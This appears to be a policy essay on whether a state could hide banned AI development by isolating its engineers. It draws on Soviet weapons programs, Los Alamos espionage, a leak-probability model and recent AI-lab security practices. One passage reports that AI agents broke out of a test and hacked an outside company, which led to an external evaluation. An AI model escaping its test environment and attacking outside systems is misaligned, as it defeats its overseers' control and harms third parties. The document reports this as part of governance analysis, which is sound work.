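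The bureau's failures are much less famous than its successes, and the people who wrote memoirs and got museums were mostly those whose aircraft flew. Of the four aircraft its main teams designed, only the Pe-2 and the Tu-2 went into mass production. That is a respectable result for any design bureau, but that count leaves out the engineers who never reached a prison bureau. Georgy Langemak, who had helped develop the rockets that the Soviet Army later fired from its Katyusha launchers, was shot in January 1938, and others died in the camps.

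A fair assessment of the prison bureaus would compare their work with what the same designers would have built in freedom. Tupolev's staff had learned their trade before the arrests, so the bureaus benefited from experience they had not had to provide. The arrests also broke up a leading design team, whose members spent months or years in cells and camps.

Compulsion is also better suited to aircraft design than to open-ended research. Officials can test whether a bomber reaches the speed they ordered, but they can't easily tell whether a researcher has no new ideas or is withholding them. A prisoner has reason to avoid an ambitious design, because the police may treat a failure as sabotage.

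After their release, Tupolev and Korolev kept working for the state until they died. Their loyalty is hard to judge because the state was the only employer of aircraft and rocket designers and didn't let them emigrate. Engineers on the Third Front faced less compulsion, and when it weakened in the 1980s, many who had other options left.

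## Does isolation keep a program secret?

Outsiders may know different amounts about a secret program. They may not know it exists, they may know of an organization but not what it really does, or they may be fairly sure what it does but unable to prove it. A state hiding AI development from its treaty partners would prefer that nobody knew about it, but it could gain years even if the partners suspected it but lacked proof.

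A program can also be secret from some outsiders and not others. Stalin's government knew about the American atomic bomb project from 1941, but Harry Truman learned what it was for only when he became president in April 1945.

### Biopreparat, a banned program under civilian cover

The closest precedent for a covert AI project is the Soviet biological weapons program. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union was one of its three official sponsors. At about the same time, Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and medicines. Some of them did, but others developed plague, anthrax and smallpox as weapons.

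Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head from 1988, later said that it employed over 30,000 people at some 40 sites, and that the whole Soviet effort, including the army's laboratories, employed about 60,000. These figures come from one defector, and many of the staff he counted knew little about the purpose of their work.

Biopreparat's existence was never secret. Some of its sites were remote and fenced, but one important institute was in Leningrad, a city of several million people. Its civilian cover probably did more than the fences to hide the weapons work, because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons.

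Outsiders did have suspicions. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from an army laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials didn't believe this but couldn't disprove it, and several prominent American scientists found the explanation plausible when Soviet doctors presented it in 1988. The security police had confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists hid tissue samples that later showed the victims had inhaled the spores. The pathologists didn't work for the program, so rules isolating its staff wouldn't have applied to them.

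Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran the Leningrad institute, was the first senior insider to reach the West. He defected to Britain in October 1989 during an approved business trip to France, when Biopreparat had existed for about 15 years. His account suggested that the program was about ten times as large as Western governments had estimated.

His testimony didn't settle the matter. In May 1990 the American and British ambassadors confronted the Soviet government in private, and it denied everything. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts delayed them and kept them out of some rooms, but the visitors saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines. The British inspector David Kelly said a technician at a virus institute in Siberia told him that the staff worked with smallpox. Senior staff then denied it. International rules allowed smallpox work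 at only two laboratories, and the institute was not one of them.

In 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program had existed, about 18 years after it began and more than two years after Pasechnik's defection. Alibek moved to the United States later that year and supplied much of the detail. Russian officials have since resumed denying that an offensive program existed.

Biopreparat's purpose therefore stayed hidden for much longer than a covert AI project would probably need. Isolation helped, since few insiders could travel and all of them risked prison or worse for talking. But Western governments were also slow to believe what they had seen, and even after 1989 they kept Pasechnik's evidence quiet to avoid weakening the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

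In explaining why he left, Alibek said he had believed that the United States had a secret program of its own until a tour of American sites in December 1991 convinced him it didn't. Staff who think the other side is cheating have less reason to report their own government, so inspections may encourage defections by showing a violator's specialists that their rivals comply.

### The spies at Los Alamos

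Los Alamos was remote and fenced, and its mail was censored, but at least four people there passed information to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs was the most valuable of them. Theodore Hall, a physicist who arrived at 18, contacted Soviet intelligence while on leave in New York. David Greenglass was an Army machinist who made parts for the bomb. Oscar Seborer, an Army engineer, was unknown to the public until historians identified him in 2019.

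None of the Soviet spies at Los Alamos had to defeat the site's physical security. Klaus Fuchs drove to Santa Fe in June 1945 and gave a courier a description of the plutonium bomb. Neither he nor Theodore Hall knew the other was a spy, so Soviet scientists could check one man's reports against the other's. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American design. By most estimates, the espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

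Wartime security officers caught none of the four. American codebreakers identified Fuchs from intercepted Soviet telegrams in 1949, and he confessed in January 1950. Isolation worked much better against Germany and Japan, which seem to have learned very little about the project, and at home, where most Americans first heard of it when the Hiroshima bomb exploded.

Vetting had failed because the spies' motives were hard to see. Fuchs and Hall acted mainly out of political belief, and neither needed much persuading. The fence and the censors could do little to stop a trusted scientist who had already decided to help another country and could occasionally leave the site on a day off.

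### When silence gives a program away

A search for responses to his own research led Georgy Flyorov to write to Stalin. In 1940 he and a colleague had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. Early in 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, he visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and nothing new on fission from the leading American specialists. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to withhold such papers.

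He guessed correctly what the silence meant, but his letter of April 1942 may not have changed much, because Soviet spies in Britain had been reporting on the bomb since the previous autumn.

A fall in publications was weak evidence by itself, since the United States was at war and many physicists had moved to radar. Flyorov's inference was stronger because nearly everyone who had been prominent in one particular subject had stopped publishing on it.

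Rudolf Peierls, the physicist who had helped work out in Birmingham that a small bomb was possible, used the same kind of evidence to look for a German project. He went through German journals and published lists of university lectures, and found most of the physicists in their usual places, teaching their usual subjects. This suggested, correctly, that Germany had no large bomb program. The Allies still feared a German bomb, because a small project could have left the lecture lists looking normal, and nobody wanted to risk the war on that evidence.

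Inspectors could look for similar signs in AI. Scher notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, already reviews open scientific literature for this purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, of which only two include tracking where researchers work, while five include protection for whistleblowers.

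The main difficulty is that researchers stop publishing for many innocent reasons. They have children, fall ill, move into management, or join a company that keeps its methods from competitors. An agreement that banned some AI research would also cause many researchers to stop publishing. Suppose 1,000 of a field's 10,000 researchers stop publishing each year for ordinary reasons, and another 200 stop because a covert project recruits them. An investigator who followed up all 1,200 would be investigating 1,000 innocent people, or five out of every six.

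A cluster of disappearances is more informative than a single one. If 30 of the 40 specialists in one narrow subject disappear within a few months, it is unlikely to be a coincidence, though a new company could have hired them. A careful violator would let its recruits keep publishing harmless work, as open research on chipmaking light sources has continued in China alongside the secret project in Shenzhen. But publishing takes up some of their time and gives them more contact with outsiders.

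### How the risk grows with the number of insiders

A common objection to large conspiracies is that someone would have talked. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this into a formula, mainly to test popular beliefs such as the idea that NASA faked the moon landings:

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

- L is the probability that an insider has exposed the secret by the end of the period.
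- t is the length of the period in years.
- N is the number of insiders, which stays constant.
- p is the probability that any one insider exposes the secret in a given year, deliberately or by accident.
- φ (the Greek letter phi) is the expected number of such leaks per year.
- e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.

The chance that one insider keeps quiet for a year is 1 − p, so the chance that all N do is (1 − p)^N. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that at least one talks. The first part of the formula adds up the risk over t years.

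Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed. One was PRISM, the internet surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden revealed after about six years. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for 25 years after a cure became available. The third was the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests, which one of its own scientists exposed after about six years. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by the time each secret came out, and calculated p from that.

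PRISM gave the lowest rate, 4.09 × 10^−6, or about four leaks a year per million insiders. The FBI case gave the highest, 2.45 × 10^−4, which is 60 times as large. Grimes used the lowest rate for his main results, to be generous to the conspirators. The table applies both rates to a ten-year secret.

| Yearly chance that an insider leaks | 300 insiders | 30,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 4.09 × 10^−6 (PRISM) | 1.2% | 68% |
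| 2.45 × 10^−4 (FBI) | 51% | over 99.9% |

At the low rate, a team of 300 is almost safe for a decade, while a program the size of Biopreparat will probably leak. At the high rate, even the small team has about an even chance of exposure. (The formula slightly understates the risk for large groups, because it treats the chance of at least one leak in a year as if it were the average number of leaks. Multiplying the yearly chances of silence directly gives 71 percent instead of 68.)

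The article also made a plainer mistake in its graphs, which showed the total probability of exposure falling over time for groups that shrink as members die. Three days after publication, a reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that this was impossible, since an exposed secret can't become secret again. Grimes (2016) fixed the equations in *Correction*. The results for groups of constant size, including those in the table, did not change.

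### Why the leak rate is so uncertain

Three cases are a small sample, and the number of insiders in each is largely a guess. For PRISM, Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA staff. Robbins (2017) objects in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that the true number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. A lower headcount raises the estimated rate. If only 300 people knew about PRISM, the rate would be 100 times higher, and a secret with 300 insiders would have a 68 percent chance of exposure within ten years instead of 1.2 percent.

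All three secrets also came out. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that nobody can count the secrets people have kept, so nobody knows what share of all secrets the exposed ones represent. Using only exposed cases overstates how likely insiders are to talk, while counting whole organizations as insiders understates it. Grimes acknowledges the first bias but thinks the second is larger. He may be right, but it's impossible to tell from three cases.

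Biopreparat provides a rough check on the two rates. If it had 30,000 insiders, the low rate gives an 82 percent chance of exposure within 15 years, which fits what happened. At the high rate, 15 years of secrecy would have been practically impossible. However, Biopreparat is another exposed case, and its number of insiders is uncertain too.

The formula also assumes that leaks are independent and that every insider is equally likely to cause one. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper that uses the model, describes it as memoryless, meaning that ten years without a leak have no effect on the risk in the eleventh. But insiders influence one another, and one person's disclosure can encourage others or bring in stricter rules that silence them. A political crisis can also weaken everyone's loyalty at once. Pasechnik and Alibek both left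 between 1989 and 1992, as the Soviet state was losing control, and no comparable insider is known to have reached the West in the 15 years before that.

A violator benefits if a few people account for most of the risk of a leak, because excluding them reduces that risk more than removing the same number at random. A project of 300 carefully chosen people should therefore leak less than 300 average employees would, provided that its vetting works better than it did at Los Alamos. Ross makes a related argument in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, that the improbability of keeping a large secret is not evidence against small conspiracies that never need to add members.

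Finally, Grimes treats any leak as fatal and considers only leaks that reach the public. Hagen objects that many leaks go nowhere because people can't tell them from rumors, and that some conspiracies need only temporary secrecy. A state racing to finish an AI system might need only two years of it. But a leak can also do damage without reaching the public. Los Alamos had at least four spies among fewer than 10,000 residents over about three years. That is a yearly rate of at least one in 7,500, more than 30 times Grimes's low estimate, yet the American public knew nothing about them. A treaty partner with good spies might likewise learn of a violation long before the public did.

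### Getting information from the staff

Personnel-based verification tries to make such disclosures more likely. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence as three separate ways to do this. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence to be the most effective methods against covert projects. These methods need little new technology, but they differ greatly in how much cooperation they need from the state under inspection.

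Encrypted messages are of little use to an employee whose computer the state controls or whose desk is under a camera. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest a formal whistleblower program in which the state regularly sends relevant employees to a building that the inspectors have secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by how long they stayed. Inside, employees could privately read what their government had declared about their work and say whether it was true. Reading the declaration could also alert employees to violations they hadn't known about. For example, an engineer might see that the government declared only half the computing their project used.

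The state might send impostors to meet the inspectors. Inspectors could compare the declared staff list with publications and social media, and ask whether the people sent know what someone in their job should know. Any impostor would also become a potential whistleblower. But the staff of a completely hidden site would not be on any declared list. Inspectors would have to hope that someone less central to the project, such as a chip supplier, a builder or an accountant, also worked somewhere they could visit.

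Rewards can help overcome fear. Scher's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests asylum that covers the whistleblower's family. Asylum would remove one of the strongest threats against staff, but only if the family could leave, which exit controls are meant to prevent.

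Rewards also attract liars. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who had received asylum in Germany, told German officials that Iraq had built mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used his story to argue for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and in 2011 he admitted he had made it up. Baker and colleagues would pay only for allegations that someone can confirm independently. This is sensible but slow. Pasechnik told the truth, and confirming his account still took more than two years.

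Interviewers need access to the staff and some assurance that the staff can speak freely. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview people who work at a facility. They look for contradictions between accounts, and a large group has trouble keeping a false story consistent. The technician who mentioned smallpox in Siberia shows how this can work. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent abuse, but an official in the room could keep a frightened employee quiet.

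Fear can lead inspectors to miss a secret program or to suspect one that doesn't exist. Before the 2003 war, the United Nations had the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private, but few agreed to talk without an official or a tape recorder present. Many outsiders took this as a sign of guilt. Iraq turned out to have no active weapons programs of the kind the inspectors were looking for, so the scientists probably feared their own government whether or not they had anything to hide.

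A reliable lie detector would solve part of this problem, but none exists. Scher lists research into better ones among his options and thinks even a weak signal could show where to look next. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend that research because governments could easily abuse the technology. Their caution seems justified, since a state trying to find potential whistleblowers would have an obvious use for it.

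Intelligence gathering is the only one of the three that a hostile state can't simply refuse, because it needs no cooperation. Arms control treaties since the 1970s have also forbidden the parties to interfere with some of each other's monitoring, such as satellite observation. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. But intelligence is hard to use as proof. A government that reveals how it knows something may lose the source, and other countries have little reason to trust a claim they can't check, especially after the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons.

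Scher would also use sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters for a covert project and see who accepts. Covert projects are vulnerable during recruitment because they have to approach people before isolating them, and those who refuse leave knowing something about the project. Stings would also make candidates suspicious of genuine secret offers.

All of these methods weaken as the group gets smaller. Baker and colleagues accept that a state might confine a violation to a few well-vetted people under surveillance, and that enough compartmentalization and loyalty might lead all of them to lie. Koopmanschap and Barten add that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces of other kinds. Using AI systems to do the engineering would shrink the group further. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train such systems to refuse to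 help with violations and to report them. Someone determined to cheat could remove that training, but whoever removed it would be another person who knew about the violation.

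## How AI laboratories restrict their own staff today

Engineers at AI companies can resign, move to a competitor and criticize their employer in public. Since about 2024 the largest American companies have adopted some of the methods that secret programs use, mainly to protect their work from rivals and foreign spies. Their experience is the most direct evidence of how AI engineers respond to restrictions.

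### How AI engineers are used to working

Modern AI grew out of university research, where people publish what they find, and companies that wanted the best scientists had to let them keep publishing. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, initially emphasized research over profit. According to Sifted, a site that covers European startups, DeepMind produced 12 percent of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, more than Microsoft or Stanford.

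Apple tried greater secrecy and partly gave it up. Its AI staff seldom published, and many outsiders blamed this for the company's trouble hiring leading researchers. In December 2016 Ruslan Salakhutdinov, its new head of AI research, told a conference that Apple's AI staff could now publish. The change fits Stern's finding that scientists accept lower pay from employers who allow open science.

Companies that kept secrets from outsiders often shared them freely inside. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT) in 2025, called it "a very secretive place". But he wrote that staff did almost everything on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and that he received about ten emails while there, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s What It’s Like to Work at OpenAI*. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI "started like Los Alamos". It grew from 1,000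 to 3,000 people in little more than a year, which put French-Owen in the top 30 percent by length of service and made it harder to trust everyone in the building, since most of them had arrived in the past year.

Engineers also know many people at rival companies, often because they used to work there. The software industry newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer found that Google was the most common source of recruits for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers at rival companies also write papers together. For example, a 2025 paper on monitoring how AI models reason had co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

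### Embargoes and "tents"

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made publishing harder. Researchers needed several approvals, and some papers had to wait six months, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025).

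One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now," according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. Google published that paper in 2017, and its rivals built their language models on the design it described, so the company had a commercial reason to become more restrictive. But Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind also held back work that showed weaknesses in Google's own models. Holding back such work protects Google's reputation more than its inventions.

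OpenAI restricted conversations as well as papers. From the summer of 2024 it used "tenting", a form of compartmentalization by project. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that while OpenAI was developing o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. The company also began scanning fingerprints at some doors, kept some technology on offline computers, and blocked other internal systems from connecting to the internet without approval.

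The measures reportedly sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI suspected was trained on ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI denied that any single incident was responsible, according to Design & Reuse. Tents would do little against such copying, because the copier needs only the public product. They are better suited to stopping an employee from taking an unpublished method to a competitor.

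The tents also made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", but added that managers had since become better at giving people access to the specific things they needed. Some of the early problems may therefore have come from poorly drawn boundaries. Neither account gives a figure for the delay.

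### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. Investigators say that cameras recorded him near the room on several dates and that security staff found a second recorder in his bag (Kanchwala, 2026, *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*). He has pleaded not guilty to a charge of eavesdropping and has not been convicted.

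Prosecutors made broader claims in November, saying that Alfozan's computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings from OpenAI throughout September, and that he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyer said he had no special or covert ties to its government and had let investigators access his phone. The Straits Times reported these claims and denials in *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). The judge had already questioned whether he should stay in custody without evidence of a more serious crime. Combs (2026) reported his release on 25 November in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*.

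If the prosecutors are right, tenting failed to protect much of what was at risk. Talks in the room covered partnerships and governments as well as research. Alfozan had no authority to enter it but allegedly did, and he allegedly used one of the company's own AI tools to look up its meeting rooms and executives' plans. OpenAI believes someone installed the device around 28 September. If so, whoever made the recordings from earlier in the month must have used another method, which nobody noticed at the time.

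### Three dismissals

At about the time OpenAI found the recorder, it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Their dispute with OpenAI grew out of two events that summer. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI allowed an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Korbak became METR's main technical contact. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning.

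According to a Wall Street Journal account republished by Mint, OpenAI security officers looking for the source of the leak asked three employees to unlock their personal phones. The officers suspected them of giving information to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. They found that some of the chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, had been set to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three employees about a week later.

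The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces OpenAI's public defence of the firings. OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the breach went beyond what they had described. It denied punishing them for raising safety concerns. It told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

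The researchers reject this account. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He said the company gave no details and never put this in writing. Balesni said he had permission to speak to Greenblatt. The three researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies says Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing anything, according to Scripps News's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Wang said OpenAI blamed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

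Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Korbak doesn't dispute using Signal, and he called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. The search of personal phones shows that an American AI company can extend its control over communication to private devices, at least during an investigation. OpenAI had earlier fired two researchers, in April 2024, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

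### Years of warnings about wide access

Reuters reported in November 2026 that OpenAI staff had been complaining about weak security since before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Its article, which The Indian Express carried, relies largely on five people familiar with the company's practices. They said that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, or "monorepo", and that anyone with access could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly.

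OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls. It also said the monorepo doesn't contain model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The reports of tents and of wide access can both be true, since a company can seal off a few projects and leave the rest open.

In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model. That year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI later fired, sent board members a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". The security firm Hacktron AI says that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' accounts and reached the company's monorepo, a single repository that holds the code for many projects. Isolating staff would not have stopped this kind of break-in, but dividing the code would have limited what the intruders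 could see.

The companies have also hired people who did this work for governments. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Turnstiles and "tented spaces" now divide the company's offices. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees. Meta put its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

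### Espionage, speed and scrutiny

In 2024 the US Justice Department accused Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, of taking over 500 confidential files while secretly working for Chinese companies, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Anthropic told investors that it expects more applicants with false identities. Vetting at the time of hiring does not address another risk it described to them, which is that foreign states and competitors might put pressure on people after they join.

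Engineers worry that tighter security will slow their work. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is too intense. He was describing executives' priorities, and some of the staff who had warned OpenAI also concluded that its management put speed ahead of security. If they are right, management thought tighter controls would slow work a lot. Management may also have underestimated the danger, so its choice is only weak evidence of how much the controls would actually slow work.

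Safety researchers object that the same rules can keep outsiders from checking whether a model is dangerous. When Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access", it excluded the designs of its models, which it considered likely to leak. A company can have an honest reason to withhold this information even though evaluators need it. A model's design can determine whether anyone can follow its reasoning, which is what Balesni and Korbak were worried about.

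In October, Reuters reported (in an article carried by The Indian Express) that Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over evaluators' reports. Ideas under discussion included having company employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at a second laboratory at the same time. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled what they published, but it could comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports.

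The Hugging Face investigation shows how access can influence evaluators without formal censorship. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they said they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this worry affected how they drafted and redacted the report.

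### How readily these engineers speak out

AI researchers object in public more often than most corporate employees. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95 percent of OpenAI's staff signed a letter in November 2023 demanding that the board resign and reinstate Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed a 2026 petition for "pacing the frontier". In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, and several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns.

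Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, attributes this boldness partly to the scarcity of top researchers, who are so hard to replace that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group that some researchers had criticized. It is mostly a few famous scientists who have such influence, and an ordinary engineer could lose a job for much milder dissent.

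The 2023 letter supported the chief executive and disclosed no technology, and the petition was about the speed of development, so both expressed opinions rather than revealing secrets. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) provides stronger evidence. In it, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic described concerns about unreleased models, speaking within two months of the three dismissals. The article reports their fears and the models' general behavior. It reveals that stronger unreleased models exist but gives no technical detail that a rival could copy. People may be willing to warn the public about a danger even if they would never leak a method.

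The dismissals may still have silenced people. Korbak said his former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organizations or raise concerns. His account is one side of a dispute, and nobody has published surveys of OpenAI's staff from before and after the firings.

### What retention figures can show

The investment firm SignalFire calculated what share of each company's recruits were still there two years later.

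| Company | Still employed after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

If people left at a steady rate, OpenAI would have lost about 18 percent of this group each year and Anthropic about 11 percent. But according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, these people joined between 2021 and early 2023, so most of the two years had passed before OpenAI introduced its first tents. The figures therefore provide almost no evidence of how staff reacted to the tents.

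SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor (Fortune, 2025). SignalFire expected some of this imbalance because Anthropic was a fashionable young company and DeepMind had a larger, long-serving staff to recruit from.

Zeki has more recent data on how many research and advanced engineering staff companies hire for each one they lose. At DeepMind, this ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In 2025, it was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

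DeepMind's publication rules became stricter during that period, but the ratio of hires to departures can't show that they drove people away, because it also falls when hiring slows. A laboratory that hires 120 people while ten leave has a ratio of 12. If it hires only 20 and ten still leave, the ratio falls to two. Anthropic's ratio is high partly because the company has been growing fast. Still, Anthropic describes its own vetting and access controls as strict, so such controls don't seem to prevent a company from attracting staff.

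Pay and rivalry are other explanations for departures. In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally made offers to leading researchers at several companies. According to OODA Loop, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers because he thought doing so would be unfair to equally talented colleagues, but he said employees were staying anyway.

Disputes over safety also led people to leave, mostly before the restrictions of 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI remained there. Jan Leike, who had helped lead that work, complained that his team couldn't get enough computing power. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* reports that Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about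 risks, so restrictions may have been one of several reasons people left.

No AI company appears to have published figures on how much time its staff lose to access controls. The closest available figure comes from one person who told Reuters that in August 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on improving its security infrastructure. That figure reflects the labor used to build protections, not the time staff lose working under them. A company could begin to measure that lost time by recording how long access requests take.

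### Compared with a full isolation regime

American AI companies have clearly adopted only one of the five parts of an isolation regime, compartmentalization, and they have done so unevenly. They control some communication through publication reviews, restricted rooms and rules on messaging apps. But staff carry personal phones and argue about their industry on social media under their own names. Their identities are generally public, and Anthropic worries about applicants who hide theirs. The Shenzhen chipmaking project, by contrast, reportedly gave its recruits false identity cards.

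The companies don't require staff to live in a closed town or move to a remote site. They also can't stop staff from going abroad, and the Chinese rules requiring approval for foreign travel reportedly come from the state. American prosecutors had to ask a judge to hold one defendant in Alfozan's case. They argued that he might flee, and alleged that a Saudi military official had bought tickets for the defendant's wife and infant son to fly to Saudi Arabia, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). The judge still released him on bond.

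Money and contracts are the main restraints on leaving. An engineer who quits may lose unvested shares, and Kokotajlo said he gave up equity so that he could criticize OpenAI. Some AI companies also use noncompete agreements, which, like a cooling-off period, bar people from joining a rival for a time. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most of these agreements, so an engineer there who dislikes an employer's restrictions can usually go straight to a competitor.

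## Could AI engineers be isolated in a secret program?

Suppose a state has signed an agreement limiting AI development and wants to carry on in secret. The claim that it could do this by isolating its engineers rests on five premises:

1. A small enough group could do the work.
2. The state could recruit the members of this group or compel them to join.
3. They would remain productive.
4. They would stay and keep silent.
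5. Their absence would not expose the project.

All five conditions have to hold for as long as the project lasts. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be about 33 percent. But the conditions affect one another. A smaller group is easier to recruit, vet and hide, so a state that needs few people is more likely to meet the others. Strict isolation helps keep people silent but makes their absence more noticeable.

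### How many people the work takes

Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, counted the people credited in companies' papers on well-known models. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, including 85 core contributors; Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, including 222 core contributors; and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, including 712 core contributors.

These counts are dated, since the models came out in 2023 and 2024. Each company also decided who counted as a contributor. The counts leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centers or work for suppliers, and OpenAI's list excludes the Microsoft staff who helped design and manage the computing infrastructure for GPT-4. Any of these people could reveal a hidden project. But the lists include people who prepared a model for public release, and a secret project wouldn't need all of them.

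DeepSeek is better evidence that a small group is enough. It had about 130 employees in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. By then it had released R1, which took about four times as much computing as the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow. But DeepSeek could hire openly and build on published research, and the 130 don't include the people who made its chips.

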